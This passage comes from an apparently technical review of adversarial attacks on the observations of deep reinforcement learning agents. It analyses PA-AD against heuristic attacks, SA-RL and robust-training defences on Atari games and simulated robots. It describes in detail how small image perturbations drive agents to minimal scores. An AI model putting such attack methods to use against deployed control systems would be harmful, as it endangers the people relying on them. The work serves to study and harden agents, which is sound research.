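| A2C | Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | −13 |
| A2C | Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 940 | 507 |
| A2C | Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 134 | 71 |
| A2C | RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 5,410 | 2,773 |

Average scores were lowest under PA-AD in every row. The Pong DQN lost almost every point it played. RoadRunner has no negative scores, so an average of 0 means the DQN scored in almost none of its 1,000 games. The Boxing DQN held up better. A Boxing score is punches landed minus punches taken, so with 19 points the DQN was still beating its opponent.

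The best heuristic attack often did most of the damage that PA-AD did, without any training. It lowered the Breakout agent's score by 282 points, compared with 312 for PA-AD. PA-AD's lead was proportionally much wider against the DQN agent on Boxing, whose score fell by 44 points under the best heuristic and 77 under PA-AD, and against the A2C agent on Alien, whose score fell by 675 and 1,108.

Planning ahead hardly matters in Freeway. The player guides a chicken up across a road and earns a point for each crossing, so the attacker only has to stop the chicken from moving up. MinBest comes close to doing this because "up" is usually the agent's preferred action. It left the agent with 12 points, compared with 9 under PA-AD. An attacker who could always prevent the upward move would bring the score to 0, so the 9 points left under PA-AD probably come from moments when the actor couldn't find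 an image that stopped the chicken, rather than from poor planning by the director.

### Comparing PA-AD with the heuristics

No heuristic was strongest in every game. Against the A2C agents, the momentum variant did best in five games, but on Seaquest it left the agent with 179 points, while MaxDiff left it with only 46. On Breakout, MaxDiff left the agent with 304 points and the momentum variant left it with 74. MinQ was also uneven in the 2021 tests on DQNs. It reduced the RoadRunner score to 7,021, compared with 16,855 for the next best heuristic, but on Pong it left the victim at 8, compared with −11 for the momentum variant. PA-AD, a single method, beat the scores in the heuristic column, which an attacker could get only by running every heuristic on every game and keeping the best result.

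PA-AD's actor also took only one gradient step per image, while most of its rivals (MinQ, MaxDiff and the momentum variant) took ten. Sun and colleagues tried four momentum values and found little difference between them. PA-AD's lead therefore comes from the behavior it pushed the victim toward, not from a better search for images. However, it needed 5 or 10 million frames of training for each victim, while the heuristics needed none.

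In their ICLR abstract, Sun and colleagues claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" the best existing attacks on Atari games and simulated robots. They repeat that claim on their project page, but also write there that PA-AD "almost always outperforms" existing methods. The weaker wording fits the results better, since SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on the simulated robot HalfCheetah.

The closest Atari result was on Seaquest, where the DQN agent scored 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under the best heuristic attack. The 33-point gap is less than one standard error (the spread between games divided by the square root of the number of games), so the two attacks tied.

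The A2C agent on Pong is a different case, although its scores of −13 and −11 look just as close. Scores in single games had standard deviations of 6 and 7, so the results of the two attacks overlap heavily from game to game. But the averages come from 1,000 games each, which makes the standard error of the difference

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2 + 7^2}{1000}} \approx 0.29$$

The gap of 2 points is about seven times that. The PA-AD attacker in this test really was slightly stronger than the momentum attack, but another PA-AD attacker trained the same way might not be.

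The choice of budgets also affects how large the leads look. With a very small budget, no attack works, and with a large one, every attack drives the agent to the lowest possible score. Sun and colleagues chose budgets in between to make the differences among attacks prominent. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but the table probably overstates PA-AD's lead at budgets chosen for other reasons. They also tried a range of budgets on three games for each type of victim, and report that PA-AD did the most damage throughout.

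An average can also hide how reliably an attack works. In the 2021 results for RoadRunner, the victim averaged 7,021 points under MinQ, with a standard deviation of 12,951. Scores can't be negative, so many games must have ended near zero and others with tens of thousands of points. Under PA-AD, the victim averaged 336 points with a standard deviation of 3,249, which suggests that it scored well in only a few games.

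### Differences between trained attackers

The spreads in the Atari results come from running many episodes against the same attacker. Training an attacker also involves chance, since the director starts from random weights and explores at random. Sun and colleagues don't report how much separately trained attackers differ on Atari, or how many they trained for each game. They repeated training with ten random seeds only for the learning curves on CartPole and Ant.

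The closest thing to a repeated Atari experiment is a comparison of results reported at different times. Under PA-AD, the Boxing DQN scored 21 in the 2021 version of the paper, 19 in the final version, and 15 in the test of the actor's parameter $\lambda$, at the value used in the main experiment. The Pong DQN's corresponding scores were −19, −21 and −19. The unattacked scores match exactly, so the victim agents were probably the same.

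For Boxing, the standard error over 1,000 games is about 0.4 points, so if all three averages came from that many games, chance can't explain differences of up to 6 points. Retraining the attacker probably explains some of them, although the code or the actor's objective may also have changed. On the A2C Pong agent, PA-AD's 2-point lead over the momentum attack is no larger than the differences between PA-AD's own results on the Pong DQN. That lead could disappear if the attacker were retrained, but the 33-point lead on Boxing is much less likely to.

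Clips on Sun and colleagues' project page show a Boxing DQN scoring 94 without an attack, 69 under the strongest earlier attack and 8 under PA-AD. These appear to be single games. Scores under attack commonly vary by more than ten points between games, so the averages, 52 under the earlier attack and 19 under PA-AD, are a better guide.

The heuristic results also changed between versions. On Seaquest, in the 2021 version, PA-AD cut the DQN's score to 2,253, while the best heuristic cut it only to 3,093. In the final version, PA-AD's result was almost the same, but the best heuristic cut the score to 2,337. Heuristics involve no training, and the DQN's unattacked score was identical in both versions, so the heuristic probably improved because its settings or code changed. Better settings might also close some of the other gaps between PA-AD and rival attacks.

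Every result except RoadRunner's also depends on a single trained victim. The 2021 RoadRunner DQN was apparently a different agent, since it scored 39,212 without an attack instead of 46,278. PA-AD lowered its score to 336, so the attack worked on both agents.

### What an untrained director would do

PA-AD's actor changes the victim's policy as much as it can even when the director chooses directions at random. Running the same actor with an untrained director would show how much the director's training adds, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a test.

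The missing test matters most for the DQNs. If the actor could carry out every request, an untrained director would make a DQN play at random, and a random player loses almost every point in Pong. Driving the score to −21 would then take no planning. At a budget of 0.0002, though, the actor probably fails on many requests, so an untrained director would waste some of its turns. The DQN's score could then be anywhere between its normal 21 and the −21 it gets under PA-AD.

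For the A2C agents, MaxDiff is a rough substitute for an untrained director, because Sun and colleagues write that PA-AD works like MaxDiff at the beginning of training. The agents scored 304 points on Breakout, 18 on Pong and 31,856 on RoadRunner under MaxDiff, and 44, −13 and 2,773 under the trained PA-AD attackers. If an untrained director does about as much damage as MaxDiff, training accounts for most of PA-AD's damage in these games.

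Planning ahead may not account for most of the damage. MinBest has a fixed goal and doesn't plan, yet it left the victim with only 86 points on Breakout. Much of what the director learned may simply be to steer the victim away from the action it would normally choose. The 30-point difference on Breakout between PA-AD and the best heuristic is a better guide to what planning added. It is imperfect because the attacks used different numbers of gradient steps and the director may also have learned which requests its actor can carry out.

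### Changes smaller than a grey level

Storing an altered image as an 8-bit file erases any change smaller than half a grey level:

$$\frac{0.5}{255} \approx 0.00196$$

Eleven of the thirteen budgets are below this limit. Like the smallest budgets that Huang and colleagues tested, they work only if nothing rounds the input after the attack.

The exceptions are the A2C agents on RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.002, and Seaquest, with a budget of 0.005. A one-step actor moves each pixel value by the full budget unless the gradient for that value is zero. Rounding would turn both changes into one grey level, about 0.0039. This would nearly double the perturbation on RoadRunner, taking it over budget, and shrink it on Seaquest by about a fifth.

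Rounding would give less protection against an attacker who expected it. Changing an input by one whole grey level moves it about 20 times as far as the Pong DQN's budget allows. If the network were linear and equally sensitive to every input, an attacker could match the effect of the Pong perturbation by changing about 1,440 of the 28,224 values by one grey level each. If the network were more sensitive to some inputs than others, the attacker could choose those and change fewer. These changes would exceed the 0.0002 limit on each value, but an ordinary 8-bit image could store them.

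Tests with such tiny budgets therefore don't show that standard agents are safe from changes large enough to store in an image file. They also don't show whether PA-AD would still beat the heuristics with such changes. On Pong it may not be able to, because a plain gradient attack can already reach the minimum score.

BankHeist offers better evidence, since Sun and colleagues used budgets of one and three grey levels against its standard A2C agent, which normally scores 1,228:

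| Budget | MinBest | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 972 | 1,095 | 436 |
| 3/255 | 697 | 913 | 284 |

PA-AD did more damage with one grey level than MinBest did with three. The averages come from only 50 games, but the gap between 436 and 697 is about eleven times its standard error. The comparison left out the momentum variant of MinBest, which was usually the strongest heuristic against the A2C agents in the main test. The result still shows that PA-AD's advantage doesn't depend on changes too small for an 8-bit image.

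### Tests with only a few inputs

PA-AD's director chooses far fewer numbers than SA-RL does, and its random choices have larger effects. The Atari scores can't show which of these differences matters more. Results on small control tasks give some indication, because SA-RL also has few numbers to choose there.

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. The agent loses a point at every step, and the game stops after 200 steps. SA-RL chooses only two numbers per step, for the car's position and velocity, and PA-AD's director chooses one of three actions. Yet PA-AD lowered the DQN's score almost to the minimum of −200, while SA-RL lowered it only to −128.

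Exploration can explain this gap, but the size of the attacker's output can't. The attacker earns the same reward at every step until the car reaches the flag, so its reward doesn't distinguish useful perturbations from useless ones until the car arrives earlier or later than usual. A small random perturbation rarely changes a DQN's action unless two actions have nearly equal values. The director's random requests change the action more often, which disturbs the rocking motion and gives the director something to learn from. Sun and colleagues also credit the actor, which rules out perturbations that affect the victim less than the budget allows.

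For MountainCar, Sun and colleagues don't report the victim's score without an attack or the number of attackers they trained. A competent agent usually reaches the flag in 100 to 120 steps, so SA-RL may have done little damage. Longer training might also have helped SA-RL.

On CartPole, SA-RL eventually did as much damage as PA-AD, so the actor's only advantage there was speed. In one passage, Sun and colleagues describe CartPole as having fewer input dimensions than actions, but elsewhere they correctly give it four inputs and two actions. The test therefore doesn't show how PA-AD performs when the victim has more actions than inputs.

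### Simulated robots

MuJoCo, a physics simulator, provides tasks of intermediate size. The agents receive measurements such as joint angles and speeds instead of images, and control several motors at once. The director chooses one target value per motor, while SA-RL chooses one number per input. The strongest heuristic was Robust SARSA, which trains a separate network to estimate the value of the victim's actions and pushes the victim towards those with low values.

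| Robot | Inputs | Motors | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Walker and HalfCheetah both have 17 inputs and 6 motors, but PA-AD did more damage to Walker and SA-RL did more to HalfCheetah, so the number of inputs did not decide which attack was stronger. Over 50 games each, both gaps are more than three times their standard errors. PA-AD also had a wider lead on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, than on Walker.

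Only Ant clearly fits the expectation that PA-AD gains most when the victim has many inputs. Sun and colleagues explain PA-AD's lead there this way, and choosing 8 numbers, as PA-AD does, is plausibly easier than choosing 111, as SA-RL does. But Nakanishi and colleagues later found SA-RL stronger than PA-AD on Ant, with other victims and training algorithms, so differences of this size can evidently depend on the victim or on how well the attacker is trained. The contrast is much greater on Atari, where SA-RL has to choose 28,224 numbers.

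PA-AD's lead over SA-RL probably doesn't come from choosing the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers, because Zhang and colleagues had also searched widely for their strongest SA-RL attackers. The SA-RL score on Walker, 1,086, is the one they published. The Robust SARSA score is the best from 30 trained value networks.

We can also use Ant to roughly estimate how much the actor contributes by itself, since PA-AD did substantial damage there from the start of training. If an untrained director matches MaxDiff on Ant, as Sun and colleagues suggest, it would lower the score from 5,687 to about 1,759, and training would then lower it to −2,580. By this estimate, the actor accounts for a little under half of the total damage and the director's training for the rest. The estimate is uncertain because the actor on Ant doesn't always push as far as it can.

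### Settings and training time

The search over 216 settings on Walker varied the learning rates and two other parameters of the training algorithm. Most SA-RL attackers did little or no damage, leaving the agent's score between 4,000 and 4,500, against its normal 4,472. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought the score below 2,000, but only one SA-RL attacker did.

This makes a large practical difference to anyone testing an agent. If someone trained ten PA-AD attackers with settings picked at random, the chance that at least one would bring the score below 2,000 is

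$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

With SA-RL's success rate of 1 in 216, the chance would be less than 5%, and it would take about 480 attackers to reach 89%. These rates apply to one victim and one grid of settings. If each setting had only one training run, as seems likely, they also mix the effect of the settings with luck in training.

PA-AD also took less time than SA-RL to train on the robots. Two million steps took 1.46 hours instead of 1.92 on Walker, and 1.40 instead of 1.76 on HalfCheetah. PA-AD saved 24% of the time on Walker, 20% on HalfCheetah and 23% on Ant, so the percentage saved didn't grow with the number of inputs. Sun and colleagues say PA-AD saves the most time on Ant because of the robot's many inputs, but the Ant attackers also trained for five million steps instead of two million. Sun and colleagues give no training times for Atari, where SA-RL's much larger output layer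 should make the difference greater.

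## Robustly trained agents under the attack

PA-AD can do damage only in states where some permitted image changes the victim's action. Defences against observation attacks try to make such states rare. Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on agents trained with two of these defences, SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues) and RADIAL (Oikarinen and colleagues), and then used PA-AD to train their own robust agent. Later researchers have used it to test new defences, though an agent can also score well under a learned attack because the attacker learned badly.

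### Training an agent to keep its action

SA-DQN adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. If $a^*$ is the agent's preferred action in state $s$, the penalty for that state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)}\, \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\tilde{s},a) - Q(\tilde{s},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

The inner part is the largest lead over $a^*$ that any other action can gain on any permitted image. Training pushes it down until $a^*$ stays ahead by at least a small constant $c$ on every permitted image. In the earlier linear example, the Q-values were 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80, and an attacker could reduce a gap by 0.14. The second action could therefore get 0.09 ahead, which would make the penalty 0.09. The agent can reduce the penalty by widening the gap or by making its Q-values less sensitive to the input.

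Finding that maximum exactly would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues calculate a limit it can't exceed. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest permitted values of every pixel and calculates the lowest and highest possible outputs of each layer in turn. The resulting range for a Q-value is usually wider than the true one, because no single image produces all the extremes. But if the lower limit for $a^*$ is above the upper limit for every other action, no attack within the budget can change the agent's action. The action certification rate is the share of frames that pass this check.

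RADIAL also uses interval bounds, but it weights each alternative action by how much the agent would lose by taking it. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, write its extra loss as

$$\sum_y D_y\, \max\big\{0,\; \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + m D_y\big\}, \qquad D_y = \max\{0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\}$$

where $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower limits, $a$ is the current action and the margin $m$ is 0.5. Suppose each Q-value in the example can move by 0.07 either way. The second action's range overlaps the first's, and it adds about 0.006 to the loss. The third action's range doesn't overlap, but it falls short of the margin and adds 0.008, because switching to it would cost the agent four times as much.

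If a linear agent had no remaining RADIAL loss at 1/255, an attack at that budget could close at most half of each gap. The agent would therefore keep its action at any budget below 2/255, but not necessarily at 3/255.

### PA-AD against SA-DQN and RADIAL

Sun and colleagues attacked agents that the developers of the two defences had released. They gave every gradient attack the same 30 PGD steps, so differences between the attacks come mainly from their goals. They trained PA-AD's director with PPO instead of ACKTR, because PPO is relatively stable. Each score is an average over 50 games:

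| Victim | Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best heuristic | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 1,037 | 988 | 999 |
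| RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 460 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 30,828 | 30,838 | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-A3C | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C | BankHeist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 | 847 | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C | BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 620 |

PA-AD's best result was on RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner with a budget of 3/255. It cut the agent's score to 1,366, compared with 9,808 under MinBest, a gap of about eleven standard errors. The other heuristics gave inconsistent results. MinQ left the score at 39,866, as high as without an attack, while random noise cut it to 23,766. Testing with MinQ alone would have made the agent look robust at that budget.

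In the other nine rows, PA-AD had no clear lead over the best heuristic. It often produced the lowest average score, but by less than two standard errors each time. It lowered SA-DQN's RoadRunner score by 17%, which is too much to be chance, but MinBest lowered it by nearly as much.

The score of RADIAL-A3C, which was trained with an algorithm closely related to A2C, barely changed on RoadRunner even at 3/255. Without an attack, it scored about a third less than SA-DQN. On BankHeist, it lost about a quarter of its score at 3/255 under both MinBest and PA-AD.

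### When the director has nothing to choose

All these victims acted deterministically. If no permitted image changes the victim's action in any state, every director earns the same reward, so training can't improve the director.

SA-DQN comes close to this on BankHeist, where Zhang and colleagues certified over 98% of its actions at 1/255. Certification covers every attack within the budget, so it explains the result better than the failure of six attacks does.

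Only a little over 47% of SA-DQN's actions on RoadRunner could be certified. An attacker might have been able to change the others, but certification can also fail because the bounds are loose. Li and colleagues tested a version of SA-DQN that used PGD instead of bounds during training. They could certify none of its Pong frames at 1/255, yet it kept a perfect score of 21 under both attacks they tried. At 3/255, the same agent fell to about −19. A low certification rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent is vulnerable.

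An agent can also be very hard to attack because it plays badly. When Li and colleagues raised RADIAL's margin from 0.5 to 0.75, their RoadRunner agent averaged 3,992 points both without an attack and under every attack up to 5/255. With a margin of 0.5, it scored 46,224 without an attack. The stricter margin had apparently produced a simple routine that hardly depended on the image.

The games in these tests were simpler than in Sun and colleagues' main experiments. Both defences use a single frame instead of a stack of four, and SA-DQN allows only six actions, or four in Pong. A single frame has 7,056 input values, so in the linear example the same budget would close a gap only a quarter as large. Using a single frame helps the defender but doesn't by itself make an agent robust. Li and colleagues' standard DQNs also received single frames, and ten steps of PGD at 1/255 still reduced their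 scores to −21 on Pong, 22 on BankHeist, and 0 on Freeway and RoadRunner.

### Training against PA-AD

Zhang and colleagues' defence, ATLA, alternates between training an agent and training an SA-RL attacker, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA.

They tested PA-ATLA on BankHeist with the standard four-frame input. Two of the baselines trained against a heuristic attack, and SA-A2C adapts the idea behind SA-DQN to an A2C agent:

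| Agent | No attack | MinBest, 1/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | MinBest, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A2C | 1,228 | 972 | 436 | 697 | 284 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 927 | 704 | 813 | 521 |
| Trained against MaxDiff | 743 | 702 | 529 | 638 | 403 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 902 | 836 | 786 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA-A2C | 1,076 | 957 | 862 | 842 | 757 |

Training with PA-ATLA lowered the agent's normal score by 12%, and the agent still scored 757 under PA-AD at 3/255. It leads SA-A2C there by about four standard errors, but at 1/255 the two agents score about the same. SA-A2C scored slightly higher under MaxDiff and SA-RL at 1/255, so Sun and colleagues' claim that PA-ATLA beat all the other robust agents under every attack isn't quite right.

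The agent that trained against MinBest kept 813 points under MinBest at 3/255 but only 521 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA might have a similar blind spot, since its main test uses the kind of attack it trained against. On Atari, it held up well against the other attacks too. On simulated robots, the results were more mixed:

| Robot | Agent | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
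| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, the ATLA agent seemed robust under SA-RL but lost almost all its reward under PA-AD. On Hopper, PA-AD made the PA-ATLA agent look much more robust than it was. The agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD, nearly 1,000 points more than under SA-RL, although both attacks had the same budget.

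Alternating training has rarely been used with DQNs. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that earlier work applied it only to algorithms that learn from the current agent's games. A DQN also learns from stored games that earlier versions of the agent played against earlier attackers.

### Later defences

Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid training an attacker. Their method, WocaR, uses interval bounds to list the actions that an attacker might be able to force in each state. A separate network, the worst-attack critic, then learns the value that would remain if the attacker always picked the most harmful one. Its training target is

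$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}(s')} Q_{\text{worst}}(s', a)$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{A}}(s')$ is the list for the next state. An ideal director would make the same calculation against a deterministic victim, but with the exact list. Loose bounds can add actions that no image produces, so WocaR's calculation leans towards pessimism. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values. WocaR also works hardest to keep the agent's action stable in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong.

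Liang and colleagues tested their agents at 3/255, averaging each score over 50 games. PGD took ten steps and had the same goal as MinBest:

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
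| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

(The PGD results for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist have the same mean and the same spread, so one may be a copying error.)

The BankHeist results are a good reason to test with PA-AD. All three robust agents seem almost unaffected by PGD, but under PA-AD, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lose more than half of their points, and WocaR loses 38%. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR scored more than six times as much as RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner.

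PGD did more damage than PA-AD to all four standard DQNs. On Freeway the agent scored 0 under PGD and 4.7 under PA-AD, and on RoadRunner the scores were 0 and 203. The strongest attack can't leave a higher score than PGD does at the same budget, so these PA-AD attacks were not the strongest possible, even against agents with no defence. The differences are small, but these agents are the easiest to attack in the comparison. This is a problem with the test, because Liang and colleagues treat PA-AD as the worst case.

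The attacker has to train against each agent separately for the scores to be comparable. For their simulated robots, Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers of each learned type, searched over settings, and reported the lowest score. Without a similar search, a PA-AD score on Atari is limited evidence about a defence.

Li and colleagues took a different approach with CAR-DQN, which trains the agent to reduce its largest errors over nearby images instead of its average error. They measured robustness on Atari with PGD, MinBest and the certification rate. PGD and MinBest don't plan ahead, and the BankHeist results above show how much they can miss. Under PGD on RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored higher than RADIAL-DQN at 1/255 (49,456 against 45,990) but lower at 3/255 (28,588 against 42,162). *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) continues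 this work and again uses PGD and MinBest, at budgets of up to 5/255.

Scores from different papers are hard to combine. In Li and colleagues' tests, RADIAL-DQN scored 42,036 on RoadRunner under MinBest at 3/255, while the RADIAL-DQN that Sun and colleagues attacked scored 9,808. Li and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent, and Sun and colleagues used a 30-step search. Li and colleagues also retrained WocaR because its released code sets up the games differently.

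Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of PA-AD, write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the most advanced defences now withstand PGD, MinBest and PA-AD. Some of these defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct the true image before the agent acts. The group attributes the defences' success to the weakness of the attacks, since noise within a budget rarely changes what an image shows. In a driving simulator, PGD at 15/255 left the pedestrians visible, while the group's own attack, which has no such budget, can erase them.

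Standard agents fail under PA-AD even though the content of their images hardly changes, so this weakness matters mainly for agents protected by robust training or denoising. If a denoiser uses earlier frames, the victim has a memory and PA-AD's optimality proof no longer applies. The actor also needs gradients through both the denoiser and the agent. Without the denoiser's gradients, it would compute perturbations that fool the agent when no denoiser is present, and the denoiser might remove them.

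### What a high score under PA-AD shows

The score under any attack within the budget is an upper limit on the score under the strongest one. A low score therefore proves that an agent is vulnerable, while a high score doesn't prove that it is robust. A lower limit has to come from a different kind of calculation, such as the one behind WocaR:

$$V_{\text{lower}}(s) \le V^*(s) \le V^{\pi_h}(s)$$

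Here $V^*$ is the victim's value under the strongest attack, and $h$ is the attack the tester found. $V_{\text{lower}}$ is the exact worst-case value over a list of actions that includes every action the attacker can force. WocaR's critic only estimates this value with a neural network, so its output isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

Sun and colleagues suggest using PA-AD as a "detector" of weak agents, and say that agents with high scores under PA-AD are very likely to be robust against other attacks. The first claim is well supported, because PA-AD exposed weaknesses in RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner. The second is consistent with their ten Atari tests, where no heuristic attack did clearly more damage than PA-AD. But it doesn't hold for the PA-ATLA agent on Hopper, or for Nakanishi and colleagues' robustly trained Ant agent, whose score fell far more under a gradient attack than under PA-AD.

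A better defence also makes the director harder to train. Suppose an agent has six actions, and an attacker can change its move in only 2% of states, and only by requesting one particular action. A director that chose requests at random would change about three moves in a game of 1,000 steps. It would have to learn which requests matter from those three moves, while the score also varied for many other reasons. An attack that needed several of these rare opportunities in a row would be even harder to discover.

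Training more attackers helps, but the number needed depends on how often a training run finds a strong attack. About a fifth of runs did on the walking robot, so ten would probably have been enough there. If only one run in a hundred finds a strong attack, there is still a 37% chance that 100 runs will all fail to find one.

Some checks can distinguish a robust agent from a failed attack. A tester can record how often the victim's action changes and compare this with the certification rate. If the tester can certify nearly every frame, that explains a high score. If the actor often changes the victim's action but the score stays high, mistakes may matter little in the game, or the director may have learned little. Running the heuristic attacks as well and reporting the lowest score from any attack would at least have revealed the cases in which plain PGD did more damage than PA-AD.

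## Other attacks that split planning from perturbing

Four years before PA-AD, researchers were building attacks that choose an action first and then an image. These attacks differ mainly in whether the planner learns which actions the image search can make the victim take.

### Planning as if the victim would obey

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) proposed the enchanting attack, which lures an Atari agent to a chosen state within a set number of steps. The attacker plans as if it controlled the agent directly. A video prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the frame that would follow any sequence of moves. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples again from the moves common among them. After a few rounds, it picks the best sequence and looks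 for an image that makes the agent take the first move. It then replans from the state the agent reaches.

Lin and colleagues found the image with the Carlini-Wagner method, a slow gradient search for the smallest change that produces a given output. They stopped the search once no input value differed from the original by more than 0.007, which is 35 times PA-AD's budget for the Pong DQN.

For each test, Lin and colleagues let the agent play to some point, made random moves from there, and used the resulting state as the target. In three of five games, the attack reached more than 70% of targets that were fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse on Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and future frames are harder to predict. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would have ended up equally close to the target, so some of the successes may not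 be due to the attack.

The enchanting attack can pursue a new target without retraining, whereas PA-AD's director learns a single goal. But the enchanting attack plans actions without checking whether any permitted image can make the agent take them. Replanning helps if the agent makes an unexpected move, but the new plan has the same flaw. If no permitted image makes the agent turn left at some spot, the attacker may keep planning a left turn there.

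### A bad policy for the victim to copy

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published an attack in the same month as PA-AD that gives the victim a complete policy to copy. They first train a separate agent on the same game with the reward's sign flipped, so that it learns to play as badly as possible. They call the result a deceptive policy, $\pi^-$. During the attack, FGSM or ten-step PGD looks for the image that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to it:

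$$h(s) = \arg\min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot|s)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Qiaoben and colleagues describe earlier attacks such as MinQ as pessimistic, because they evaluate actions as if the victim would play almost normally afterwards. This is why MinQ steers the victim away from the room in the earlier fork example. Qiaoben and colleagues' own attack is optimistic, because it assumes that the victim will then play almost as badly as possible. It values the room at −10, as if the victim always took the bad exit. The budget allows only −2, but this error doesn't matter here because the attack still sends the victim to the right.

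Qiaoben and colleagues tested this attack on simulated robots controlled by agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. Sun and colleagues used the same setting for PA-AD, and the unattacked scores differ by less than 5%. Three robots had equal or nearly equal budgets:

| Robot | Budget, deceptive policy | Score, deceptive policy | Budget, PA-AD | Score, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 112 | 0.075 | 160 |
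| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −315 | 0.15 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −841 | 0.15 | −2,580 |

The attacks performed about equally on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where their results differed by less than two standard errors over 50 games each. PA-AD was far stronger on Ant. The comparison gives PA-AD an advantage, because Sun and colleagues reported the strongest of 50 attackers, while Qiaoben and colleagues used the deceptive policy with the median reward out of five. A planner that ignores the budget can therefore do as well as one trained with its actor, at least on some robots.

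The Atari results suggest that the plan helps only if the image search is good enough. The table gives the scores of DQN victims over five games each. "Best earlier attack" is the lowest score under any of three older gradient attacks, with one step or ten:

| Game | No attack | Best earlier attack | Deceptive policy, 1 step | Deceptive policy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 158 | 194 | 14 |
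| SpaceInvaders | 509 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 134 | 308 | 7 |

The deceptive policy beat the older attacks only on SpaceInvaders when it used one step, but in all three games when it used ten. The A2C results are less consistent, since the Qbert agent scored 301 points under the ten-step attack and only 47 under the one-step attack. These attacks limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel, so their scores aren't directly comparable with PA-AD's.

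Qiaoben and colleagues also prove that their attack beats a rival if the victim copies the deceptive policy closely enough. They measure the copying error by $\beta_1$, the largest relative difference between the victim's probability for any action in any state and the deceptive policy's. The condition is

$$\beta_1 < \frac{-\sqrt{2}\,\gamma C + \sqrt{2\gamma^2 C^2 + 4\Delta(1-\gamma)^3}}{2(1-\gamma)C}$$

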